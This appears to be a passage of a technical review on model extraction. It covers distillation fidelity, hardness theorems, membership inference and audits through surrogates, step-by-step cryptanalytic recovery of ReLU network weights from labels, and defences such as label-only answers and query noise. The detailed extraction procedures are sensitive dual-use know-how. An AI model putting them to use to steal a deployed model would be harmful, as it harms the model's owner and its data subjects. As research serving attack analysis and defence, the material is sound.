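If training reliably found a network that reproduces the target, different starting points would lead to the same behaviour, and chance would matter less. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether training does this. They often gave the student the same design as its teacher, so the teacher's own weights would be a perfect match. They also trained the student on all the teacher's scores, so a lack of information in the answers can't explain a failure to match.

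Distillation worked as expected with a small network. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits from only 200 images and was 84% to 86% accurate, so it made many mistakes that a student would have to copy. Students trained on its answers to 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 further characters agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on less than 80% of test images, even with many generated images added to its training data.

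Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations. The student might be trained on too few inputs, or the wrong kind, so that many different students fit the answers. Or training might fail to find a student that fits even those answers.

One experiment varied the student's training inputs, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. With ordinary crops and flips of the images, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of the test images. The best of many other alterations gave 86%, and training on images the teacher had never seen gave about 85% at best. A student trained by a different, independent teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well. Much of the agreement therefore reflected general competence.

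With 50,000 generated images added to the training data, the student matched its teacher on only 95% of the images it had trained on. This fell to 60% when rotations, vertical flips and colour changes were combined. A student that doesn't match its teacher on its training images can't be expected to match it on new ones.

One experiment on why agreement stalls used a smaller network, ResNet-20. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, ten times the usual number, agreement was 83.3%. Other runs started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, training settled on a student that differed substantially from the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

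The loss has many low points, and training that starts far from the teacher's trained weights ends in a different one from the teacher's. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights, which fits what Jagielski and colleagues saw.

A copier who sends more varied queries rules out more wrong surrogates, but also makes the remaining answers harder to fit.

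Xiao and colleagues got most of their improvement from wider layers, which seems to contradict Stanton and colleagues' finding that a larger student hardly helped. The number of queries may explain the difference, since the data-free copiers sent tens of millions. When Xiao and colleagues widened the ActiveThief surrogate, which had 50,000 real pictures, fidelity on CIFAR-10 rose by about four points. But MAZE, with 50 million queries, gained only three points from extra width on the same task, so a large query budget is not enough by itself.

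Later studies have confirmed the gap but disagree about how much it matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students always fell short of full agreement, and that on small data sets, students that matched their teachers more closely gained more accuracy. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-10, with five runs each. Agreement was about the same for all four pairs, but only some of the students became more accurate. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation raised agreement, but that the correlation between agreement and student performance was weak and not statistically significant.

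*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examined which mistakes pass from teacher to student in classifiers that identify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, cutting the average divergence by more than half. It removed many more mistakes than it added. But on the jets where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes, which is a success if the goal is to copy the teacher faithfully.

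### Wrong designs, missed regions and missing distances

A copier also has to guess the target's design. If it trains a linear surrogate on a nonlinear target, the surrogate's error can't fall below ν, the best error any linear model can achieve. The limit is harder to identify for neural networks, because a large enough network can approximate almost any target, but training may not find the approximation.

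Xiao and colleagues copied a ResNet-18 with surrogates that needed similar amounts of memory. On CIFAR-10, a widened ResNet-18 reached 97.8% fidelity, and three separately trained networks combined reached 92.2%. A ResNet-50, which is deeper and used more memory than either, reached only 82.8%, although a slightly different design had barely lowered fidelity on this task.

Other errors persist because no query has landed on them. Suppose the target treats one input in 10,000 differently, and the copier sends 10,000 random inputs. The probability that they all miss this region is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or 37%. If they do, the surrogate mislabels the whole region, which lowers fidelity by 0.01 percentage points, and a test on another 10,000 random inputs has the same 37% chance of missing the error. Uncertainty sampling doesn't help if the surrogate is confident there, and a deliberate search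 takes as many queries as finding any rare "yes".

Labels also don't show how far each input lies from the boundary, and they can't determine the scores. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) adds that adding the same linear function of the input to every logit doesn't change any label.

In practice, fidelity is hard to achieve because the surrogate has to place its boundary where the hidden classifier does. Suppose the classifier answers "yes" for one input and "no" for another, and its boundary crosses the line segment between them once. The two labels don't show where it crosses. If every position is equally likely and the surrogate puts its boundary at the midpoint, it will disagree with the classifier on a quarter of the segment on average. Bisection would locate the crossing, but only on that segment, and the surrogate has to infer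 the rest of the boundary from its training.

### What theorems rule out

Some networks are hard to copy for any method. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for functional equivalence with the hidden-region networks mentioned earlier. The building block is a bump made from three ReLU neurons:

ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b)

where m is halfway between a and b. This is zero up to a, rises until m, falls back to zero at b and stays there. The network makes one bump for each of k features, scales them to a height of 1, adds them up, subtracts k − 1 and applies another ReLU. The output is positive only when all k features lie within narrow ranges.

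If each feature can take p values, there are p<sup>k</sup> such regions that don't overlap, and the copier may have to test them one at a time. This doesn't rule out high fidelity on an ordinary distribution, since a surrogate that always returns zero agrees with the target on all but about one in p<sup>k</sup> evenly spread inputs.

The same building block shows why no known method can check functional equivalence quickly in every case. Three neurons can be set up to produce a positive output only when the numbers assigned to the switched-on features add up to a chosen total. Deciding whether such a network ever differs from one that always returns zero then means deciding whether any subset of the numbers has that total, which is an NP-complete problem.

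A separate barrier affects learners that use only averages over the data, such as the average of a feature multiplied by the label, where each average has a small error. Gradient descent is similar because each step uses the average gradient over a batch.

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) applies this to targets with random weights whose neurons output only a sign. Each layer makes the outputs for two different inputs less related. After many layers the labels look random, and every average is close to zero whichever network produced them. How much a learner can achieve falls exponentially with depth, and once the depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of features, no efficient learner of this type succeeds. Jagielski and colleagues concluded from this that a surrogate trained in the usual way needs a number of samples exponential in the target's depth to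 copy it.

The original proof covered only sign neurons. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extended it to a wide range of other neurons. But both results concern random networks, and shallower random networks could be learned in the 2019 paper's experiments.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that networks don't have to be deep to be hard to learn. For some ReLU networks with two hidden layers and normally distributed inputs, a learner limited to averages needs more queries than any polynomial in the number of features, unless its averages are extremely precise. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows, under assumptions from complexity theory, that no efficient learner can learn networks with a single hidden layer and random-looking weights for every possible distribution of inputs.

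A copier can choose its inputs, which those learners can't. The 2022 paper also covers this case, using pseudorandom functions. These are easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient observer can tell their outputs from random ones. If a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers can compute some of these functions, then no efficient method can learn every network of that depth from labels, even if it chooses its own queries.

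In this case the answers contain enough information to identify the key, but the copier has no feasible way to compute it. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, so by the counting argument a little over 256 yes-or-no answers would normally single out the right one.

Therefore, no copying method can succeed on every network. These proofs give no reason to think that fraud detectors or image classifiers trained on ordinary data are among the hard cases, and surrogates with fidelities above 90% suggest that many are not.

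### Accuracy is enough for theft

Whether a stalled surrogate is good enough depends on what the copier wants it for. Someone who wants a working product needs only accuracy, which the surrogate often reaches early. Jagielski and colleagues trained an SVHN surrogate on 4,000 answers and the rest of the training images, unlabelled. It was 97.07% accurate, against 97.36% for the target.

Matching the teacher more closely can make a student less accurate, as Stanton and colleagues found when they added generated images to the CIFAR-100 training data. With few such images, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two sometimes disagree.

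Baltz and colleagues doubt that a high-fidelity copy is worth as much as the original. They made variants of several surrogates, including one that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Even when they switched off only 1% to 3% of its units, the most different variant disagreed with it on 8% to 10% of people. A thief who sells income predictions may not care about such disagreements if the accuracy is the same, but they matter more if customers expect the original's decisions.

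Separately trained surrogates might differ more than these variants of a single one, but Baltz and colleagues did not test it.

### Errors that carry over

A surrogate needs to make the same errors as the target if it is to reveal the target's weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues tested this with slightly altered images, like those in the table of random effects above. They found alterations that made the surrogate err and counted how often the target erred on the same images. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result before and after they changed the surrogate's training.

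| Task | Method | Fidelity | Errors that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Data-free extraction | 58.6% → 94.3% | 18.6% → 97.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 71.5% → 96.5% | 16.7% → 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ActiveThief | 78.1% → 86.3% | 24.1% → 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data-free extraction | 91.4% → 99.0% | 85.4% → 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 68.8% → 82.5% | 69.7% → 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 83.5% → 87.9% | 39.4% → 47.2% |

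For every method, more errors carried over when fidelity rose, but fidelity poorly predicted differences between methods. On CIFAR-10, the original ActiveThief surrogate agreed with the target on 83.5% of test images, and 39% of errors carried over from it. The MAZE surrogate agreed on only 68.8%, yet 70% of errors carried over.

The likely reason is that fidelity on test images mostly reflects inputs far from any boundary, but a small alteration changes the label only near a boundary. MAZE builds its queries to expose disagreement between surrogate and target, while ActiveThief picks its queries from unrelated photographs. Xiao and colleagues also compared the networks neuron by neuron and found that many more of the target's neurons had a close counterpart in the MAZE and data-free surrogates than in ActiveThief's.

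Ordinary training also produces the least agreement near the boundary, as the 65% to 74% for altered images shows. When Jagielski and colleagues recovered a small network's weights directly, all the errors they found on the copy also occurred in the target.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means telling whether a particular record was in the target's training data, for example whether a hospital trained its model on a patient's file. It works when a model's outputs are different for its training records than for others, usually more confident. A surrogate is useful for this only if it reproduces that difference, which labels don't show directly.

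Oksuz and colleagues ran the same membership test on their targets and on the surrogates they trained on labels. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random record that was not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the AUC for each surrogate, with its fidelity in brackets.

| Records | Low budget | Middle budget | High budget | Target itself |
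|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.59 (47%) | 0.84 (77%) | 0.90 (91%) | 0.89 |
| Purchase | 0.57 (59%) | 0.72 (73%) | 0.87 (96%) | 0.87 |
| Texas Hospital | 0.52 (55%) | 0.72 (78%) | 0.81 (89%) | 0.84 |

A surrogate with a fidelity of 50% or 60% revealed almost nothing about membership, while one with about 90% revealed nearly as much as the target. For the purchase records, the paper's discussion gives an AUC of 0.865 for the surrogate trained on the middle budget of 100,000 queries, but according to its table, this AUC took a million queries. On the hospital records, the surrogate revealed clearly less than the target when the test had to keep false alarms rare, which is when an accusation would be most credible.

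These targets were easy cases because the researchers had overfitted them on purpose. Xiao and colleagues' image classifiers gave more mixed results. On CIFAR-10, their improved training raised the share of correct membership guesses from 72% to 82% for data-free extraction and from 68% to 79% for ActiveThief. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, the share was between 50% and 52% for every surrogate, including the one with 96.5% fidelity. The target itself probably revealed little about its training images, in which case no copy could reveal more.

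### Audit

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares two common ways for an auditor to check whether a lender approves one group more often than another. The auditor can copy the lender's model and measure the gap in approval rates on the copy, or send the model applicants from each group and compare their approval rates directly.

Measuring the gap between the groups directly takes the same number of queries however complex the model is. By the usual formula for two proportions, about 1,200 applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within four percentage points with 95% confidence. Copying the model first takes more queries as the complexity of the model's family grows, measured for example by its VC dimension.

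A copy can also be much less faithful for one group than for another, because the copying procedure doesn't account for groups. Suppose a surrogate has 95% fidelity and the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants. If the disagreements are spread evenly, the approval rate measured for each group is off by at most 5 points. If they all fall in the smaller group, they affect half of its members, and its measured approval rate could be off by up to 50 points. An auditor who relies on a surrogate therefore needs to know its fidelity for each group.

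Even that may not settle the matter, since the gap also differed among the near-identical variants that Baltz and colleagues made.

A copy does have one advantage over the direct comparison, which gives only the size of the gap. The auditor can examine the copy in any way and look for the reasons behind the gap. Ajarra and Basu propose a method in between. The auditor sends pairs of applicants, one from each group, and for each pair the owner returns only the difference between the two decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average of these differences is the gap, and sorting them by features such as income shows where it is largest.

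An auditor learns much less about the model from these answers than from labels. Ajarra and Basu proved that choosing a limited set of such queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, and in their experiments several different models still fitted the answers after the auditor had accurately estimated the gap between the groups. A lender that approves everyone and one that rejects everyone, for example, both return 0 to every query, so the auditor correctly finds no gap but cannot tell which lender it is auditing.

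## Recovering a network's weights from labels alone

A copier who calculates the target's weights, instead of training a surrogate, avoids the chance effects that kept agreement near 93%. If the target is a network of ReLU neurons, its decision boundary is made of flat pieces. The copier can use labels alone to find where these pieces meet, and can calculate the weights from those places. The hardness theorems rule out a method that works on every network, but researchers have now recovered the weights of small networks trained on real data.

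### Flat pieces and corners

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off, with an output of zero, when the sum is negative. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its raw outputs are linear functions of the input. The network therefore divides the input space into cells, with a different linear formula in each. Inside a cell, the decision boundary is flat. It can bend only where it crosses into another cell, because some neuron switches there.

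Suppose a target has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

- A = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub>)
- B = ReLU(x<sub>2</sub>)
- C = ReLU(10 − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

The network answers "yes" when 2A + 2B + C − 11 is positive. Near the origin C is on, and the formula simplifies to |x<sub>1</sub>| + |x<sub>2</sub>| − 1. The decision boundary is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

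Neuron A switches on the line x<sub>1</sub> = 0, which passes through the top and bottom corners. A copier who finds these two corners can draw the line through them. A neuron's weights are perpendicular to the surface on which it switches, so A's weights must be a multiple of (1, 0). The left and right corners give B's weights in the same way. Neuron C switches on the line x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> = 10, which does not touch the diamond, so none of the corners lie on it.

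### From bends to weights

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, describe how to do this with many inputs and many layers. The copier collects bends as follows:

1. Take two random inputs with different labels and bisect the line between them to find a point on the decision boundary.
2. Find a second boundary point close by and continue in a straight line through the two.
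3. Stop when the line leaves the boundary, because the boundary has then bent.
4. Measure the direction the boundary faces on each side of the bend.

In the last step, the copier moves a boundary point slightly along one feature and searches for the change in another feature that returns it to the boundary. The ratio of the two changes gives the ratio of two components of the direction. With 784 pixels, this takes hundreds of searches on each side of every bend.

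The two flat pieces of a 784-pixel network's boundary meet in a 782-dimensional space, which lies within the 783-dimensional surface where the neuron switches. One bend therefore leaves the surface free to turn in one way, about the bend, like a door on its hinge. A second bend of the same neuron normally fixes the surface.

The copier can't see which neuron caused a bend, so it tests whether two bends fit a common surface. Bends from different neurons in the layer almost never do, just as two lines drawn at random in a room almost never lie in one plane. The copier groups the bends that fit and calculates one neuron's weights from each group, up to a common factor.

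### Which side is on

A positive factor doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. But if the factor is negative, the signs of the neuron's weights and constant are all reversed, so it switches on the same surface but is on where the original is off. The copier can't calculate the neuron's output without knowing the sign, and for a layer of 256 neurons there are 2<sup>256</sup> combinations of signs to try.

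Carlini and colleagues determine the sign by measuring how soon the boundary bends again on each side of a neuron's bend. Suppose the copier moves away from the bend until that neuron's weighted sum has changed by 1. The sums of the other d neurons in the layer change by roughly 1/√d each, so the squares of their changes add up to about 1. On the side where the neuron is on, its own change adds another 1, so the layer's output changes by about √2, or 1.4. On the other side the neuron stays at zero, and the output changes by about 1. Neurons in later layers should therefore change faster on the "on" side, and one of them should switch sooner.

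The copier walks along the boundary in both directions to the next bend and votes for the side with the shorter walk. It ignores bends caused by earlier layers, which it can recognise because it already has their weights. In the middle layers of their test network, Carlini and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1.2 instead of 1.4, so many votes are wrong. If 55% of votes are right, the copier needs about 1,000 votes for 99% confidence.

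### One layer at a time

In the input space, only the first layer's switching surfaces are flat throughout. A second-layer neuron's surface bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. Once the copier has the first layer's weights and signs, it can calculate that layer's outputs for any input. The second layer's surfaces are flat in terms of these outputs, so the copier repeats the procedure with the outputs in place of the original inputs, and continues this way to the last layer.

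A bend contains no information about the weights attached to neurons that were off in the preceding layer, and often about half of those neurons are off. If each neuron were on half the time, a dozen bends would usually be enough to see all the weights of a neuron with 256 inputs. But some neurons are on much less often. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, a few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, while later layers could require millions.

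### From raw outputs to labels

Researchers first recovered weights from networks that return raw outputs. A copier can use these outputs to estimate the gradient, which jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. This lets it find switches throughout the input space, not just on the decision boundary.

Jagielski and colleagues used raw outputs to recover networks with one hidden layer. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Körding extended the approach to deeper networks, and Carlini, Jagielski and Ilya Mironov reduced the number of queries. The largest network Carlini's group recovered had 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters. For most networks, they had to find the neurons' signs by trying combinations. In 2024, Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for recovering the signs and tested it on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25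 million parameters.

All these methods assume raw outputs with 64-bit precision, and their inventors described returning only labels as a defence. Later that year, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, showed that this defence is incomplete. On each flat piece of the boundary, a two-class target behaves like a linear classifier, and labels are enough to find that classifier's formula up to scale. For a network with n hidden neurons, the formulas for n + 1 well-chosen combinations of on and off neurons determine all the weights.

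The difficulty is that the copier can't tell which combination produced which formula. Chen and colleagues try the possible assignments, build a network from each and discard those that don't fit the labels. With k hidden layers, the work grows in proportion to

n · 2<sup>n² + n + k</sup>

For four neurons in two layers this is about 17 million, and for ten neurons in two layers it is about 5 × 10<sup>34</sup>. Their test networks had at most four hidden neurons, although one had 25,120 inputs and so about 100,000 parameters. Copying it took 107 million queries, and the copy matched the target on all one million random inputs tested. Carlini and colleagues describe the method's query count as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues conclude that it doubles with each added neuron.

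Carlini and colleagues presented their own method at Eurocrypt 2025. It uses a fixed number of votes per neuron instead of searching over signs, and it handles any number of classes. They tested it on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision and got every sign right, though 13 neurons needed a second round of votes.

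However, this test was a white-box proof of concept, in which the researchers calculated the boundary's directions from the target's weights instead of searching for them with queries. For each layer, they also assumed that the copier had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. Their timings leave out grouping the bends, which they estimated would take a simple program weeks. Without these steps, recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. The test shows that each step works when it starts from exact information, but not that errors stay small when each layer's recovery depends on the previous one.

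Carlini and colleagues later added a run that used only labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* points out that the run's target was an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its weight vectors were at right angles to one another, and its constants kept each neuron on for about half of the inputs. Both choices make the signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

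### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim of polynomial time assumes that the copier can efficiently find bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) tested this assumption in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, then fed them random noise and recorded how often each neuron was on. In deeper layers, the most extreme neurons were almost always on or almost always off, and the probability of seeing them in their rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

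They also collected a million bends and found that each neuron's share was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. This is the chance that the neuron is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other. The chance is 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time and 0.000002 for one that is off for a single input in a million, so the second neuron's bends are 250,000 times rarer.

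Leaving out a neuron that is almost always off does little harm, because the copy will still be right whenever the neuron is off, but leaving out one that is almost always on is a serious problem. Neuron C in the diamond example has no corner of its own, but it contributes −x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> to the formula for every side, and without it the boundary would not be a diamond. In a deep network, such a neuron affects the sums of the whole next layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one of them in the ninth layer, their weights for the tenth were slightly wrong, and beyond a certain point collecting more bends hardly helped.

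Their remedy, *cross-layer extraction*, uses the fact that a neuron that is always on never needs its ReLU. Its output is a linear function of its inputs, so the copier can merge it into the next layer. Suppose P is always on and equals z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub> + 10, where z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are outputs of the layer before it. A neuron in the next layer switches where 2A + 3P − 4 = 0, and A is an ordinary neuron that the copier already knows. Substituting for P gives

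2A + 3z<sub>1</sub> − 3z<sub>2</sub> + 26 = 0

The copier can calculate A, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> for any input, and the surface is flat in terms of these three quantities. The usual procedure gives the coefficients 2, 3 and −3 up to a common factor, and the last two show that P's weights are in the ratio 1 to −1. The copy then includes P without a ReLU. If several neurons in a layer are always on, the copier can recover only mixtures of their weights, but a copy with enough of these mixtures produces the same outputs.

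Ito and colleagues tested this on networks with 1, 2 and 13 such neurons in the fourth layer and recovered the mixtures almost exactly. They assumed, as the original method does, that the bends are measured without error. A copy made this way is wrong only where a neuron leaves its usual state. If each of 13 neurons does so on at most one input in a million, the copy is wrong on at most 13 inputs in a million.

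Both sides of the dispute are partly right. Carlini and colleagues had set aside neurons that don't shape the boundary because they thought them unlikely in normally trained networks, and their network had only four hidden layers. Ito and colleagues show that the problem does arise in trained networks with 20 layers. A copier who wants functional equivalence has to find the rare inputs on which these neurons switch, and the work required is still exponential. A copier who only wants high fidelity on a stated distribution can use cross-layer extraction instead.

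### A complete extraction

In September 2026, the same three researchers reported the first complete extraction of trained networks with several hidden layers using only labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* replaces the walks along the boundary with a calculation on bends the copier has already found, so finding the signs takes no further queries.

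When the boundary crosses a neuron's surface from the off side to the on side, the boundary's direction changes by some multiple of the neuron's weights, traced back to the input. In the diamond, crossing x<sub>1</sub> = 0 from left to right changes the direction from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is a multiple of A's weights. The multiple differs in size and sign from bend to bend, so the angle between the boundary's direction and the neuron's weights varies more on the on side. After a correction for the uneven directions of the other neurons' weights, the predicted variance is about three times as large on the on side, and around 45 bends should be enough to see the difference.

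In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 bends per neuron gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in layers two to five. Voting by walks got 337 right with the same bends. Both methods had exact information about the bends and the earlier layers, so the test measures only how well each method finds signs.

A real extraction has to cope with errors, and grouping the bends becomes harder in deep layers:

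- Bends that belong to the next layer can fit a common surface and look like a neuron that doesn't exist. The copier follows the supposed surface to a new place and checks whether the boundary really bends there.
- A piece of the decision boundary itself can pass for a neuron's surface. The copier rejects a candidate if its weights line up with the measured directions of the boundary at nearly every bend in the group.
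- Some weights stay hidden because the neuron they come from is off at every bend collected. The copier searches for bends where that neuron is on, or calculates the weight from the next layer by cross-layer extraction.

Finally, the copier checks all the signs together against the directions it has measured and reverses any sign that makes them fit better.

The researchers trained four networks with 784 inputs, ten classes and 16 neurons in each hidden layer. They measured agreement on 100,000 images of random noise.

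| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Time to calculate weights, without signs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

Finding the signs took less than two minutes for each four-layer network. The copier recovered every neuron that was on for more than 1% of the noise images, and no hidden neuron's weights, scaled to length 1, were off by more than 0.00001. The paper suggests that rounding errors and the missing neurons may explain the remaining disagreement. The four-layer MNIST network had no missing neurons, so its 1.5% disagreement must come from numerical errors.

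Noise is a convenient but limited test. A neuron that is almost always off for noise could be on for many handwritten digits, and a copy missing that neuron would then make mistakes on the images that matter to customers. The recovered weights are accurate enough that the copy probably agrees closely with the original on real digits, especially where no neurons are missing, but the paper doesn't report that agreement.

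The times also leave out the queries, which are by far the largest expense. Collecting bends used almost all of them, at about 265,000 per bend. At a thousand queries per second, 5.3 billion queries would take two months and 106 billion would take more than three years. At Amazon's 2019 price, they would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million respectively. The copied networks have about 14,000 parameters, and a laptop can train them in minutes. By the counting argument, about 80,000 labels could in principle contain 20 bits for every parameter of a four-layer network, so the method uses tens of thousands of times more queries than that minimum.

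### Distance from deployed models

All these label-only methods assume that the copier knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. Owners of hidden classifiers rarely publish this. A wrong guess is more damaging here than in distillation, where a surrogate of a different design can still reach high fidelity.

The copier must also be able to send any numbers as input, specified to many decimal places. Chen and colleagues located boundary points to within 10<sup>−12</sup> or less. For a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons, improving this precision to 10<sup>−14</sup> reduced the largest error in any parameter from 0.0007 to 0.000005. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is about 0.004 of the range, which is billions of times too coarse. Such a file also can't hold the negative values that make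 up half of the random noise in these tests.

The target network must also calculate precisely. Carlini and colleagues note that using more bits shrinks rounding errors exponentially for modest extra computation, but only the network's owner can choose to do this. Many services run their networks in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic to save money, which blurs the position of every bend.

The methods also apply only to fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives input from the entire previous layer. This design is poorly suited to images. The CIFAR-10 network of Carlini and colleagues classified 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for this design. The CIFAR-10 targets in the surrogate experiments used other designs, and most were more than 90% accurate.

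## Limiting what a querier can learn

Every defence against copying also affects honest customers, and Zhao and colleagues describe the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful as critical. The simplest defence is to return less information with each answer.

### Shorter answers

If a service returns only labels, without scores, the copier can no longer solve equations and has to search for the boundary. For the 64-feature digit classifier, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 labels, compared with 64 queries when scores are returned. This raises the copier's bill from less than a cent to nine cents. Rounding scores to two decimals protects the classifier less, since the counting minimum is 127 queries with rounded scores and 842 with labels alone. Returning only the top five of 1,000 scores made almost no difference to the ImageNet copies.

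Returning only labels makes a classifier less useful to customers who need a ranking. Suppose a hospital wants to send the 50 riskiest of 1,000 patients to a specialist, and the service answers "yes" for 200 of them. Without scores, the hospital can't tell which 50 to choose. Rounded scores would usually be enough for this, so they may suit an owner with such customers.

An owner can also leave the label unchanged but falsify the probabilities returned with it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods. In 2019 Orekondy and colleagues altered the probabilities to distort the copier's gradients as much as possible. In 2021 Ma and colleagues retrained the target to spread its probability evenly over the wrong classes, which removes the information about similar classes that makes soft targets useful. But a copier can discard the probabilities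 and train on the labels, so if the labels stay correct, falsifying the probabilities protects the target no better than withholding them. It also gives customers probabilities they can't trust.

### Random wrong answers

A service could also flip each yes-or-no answer with some probability r, whatever the input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that if r is below one half, this multiplies the number of queries by at most

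8 ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2r)<sup>2</sup>

Here q is the number of queries the copier needs without noise. The copier's original method is allowed to fail with probability δ, and the noise adds another δ, so the overall confidence is 1 − 2δ.

In the proof, the copier sends each query k times and takes the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random outcomes, the majority is wrong with probability at most e<sup>−k(1−2r)²/2</sup>. If this is at most δ/q for each of the q queries, all the majorities are right with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting k = 2 ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2r)<sup>2</sup> is enough, so the published constant of 8 is larger than necessary.

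For q = 900, r = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, ln(q/δ) is 9.8 and (1 − 2r)<sup>2</sup> is 0.04. The factor is therefore 1,960, which gives about 1.8 million queries, or $176 at Amazon's 2019 price. With the constant 2, the total would be about 441,000 queries.

In their experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed only 36,546 queries, or $3.65, to copy the same classifier to the same precision with r = 0.4. They used a learner designed for noise, which splits the 64-feature problem into 63 smaller ones and combines the results. It must be given the flip rate in advance, but it can move on without first confirming any single answer.

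An answer that is wrong with probability 0.4 carries only 0.029 bits, and the classifier takes about 841 bits to specify, so by the counting argument even an ideal learner needs about 29,000 queries for near-certain success. The experiment used about a quarter more than that, which leaves little room for improvement. The table repeats the calculation for other flip rates and shows how each rate affects customers of a classifier that is 90% accurate without noise.

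| Flip rate | Most queries needed, by the proposition | Fewest queries needed, by counting | Accuracy for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110,000 | 1,600 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 282,000 | 4,500 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 1,764,000 | 29,000 | 58% |

A flip rate of 0.1 less than doubles the minimum number of queries the copier needs, but it almost doubles the number of wrong answers customers get. At 0.4, copying still costs only a few dollars, and the service is only slightly better than random guessing.

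Voting works only if the service draws a new random number for every query. An owner could avoid this by answering consistently from a decoy, a model that differs slightly from the hidden one. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) analyses this case for two-class targets. If the decoy reduces the service's usefulness by a share ε, a copier who only fits a surrogate to the answers can't get closer than ε to the hidden model. Limiting the copier to 97% fidelity therefore means giving customers answers that differ from the hidden model's 3% of the time. The surrogate can still match the decoy perfectly, which is enough for a thief if customers are happy with the decoy.

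### Noise near the boundary

Noise harms customers less if it affects only borderline inputs. In 2014 Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a linear classifier that keeps a normal distribution over weight vectors instead of a single vector. The service draws a new vector for each query and uses it to answer.

Suppose the weighted sum for a given input varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If its average is 2, the answer differs from the usual one 2.3% of the time. This rises to 31% at an average of 0.5 and 46% at 0.1. Most customers see a stable answer, but two identical borderline applicants may get different decisions.

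This defeats learners that search for the boundary, because their later queries fall ever closer to it, where each answer is nearly a coin toss. By the formula above, a query ten times closer to the boundary needs about 100 times as many repetitions. On 15 data sets, the copies' error was typically ten times larger than with a fixed model, and the classifier lost no notable accuracy.

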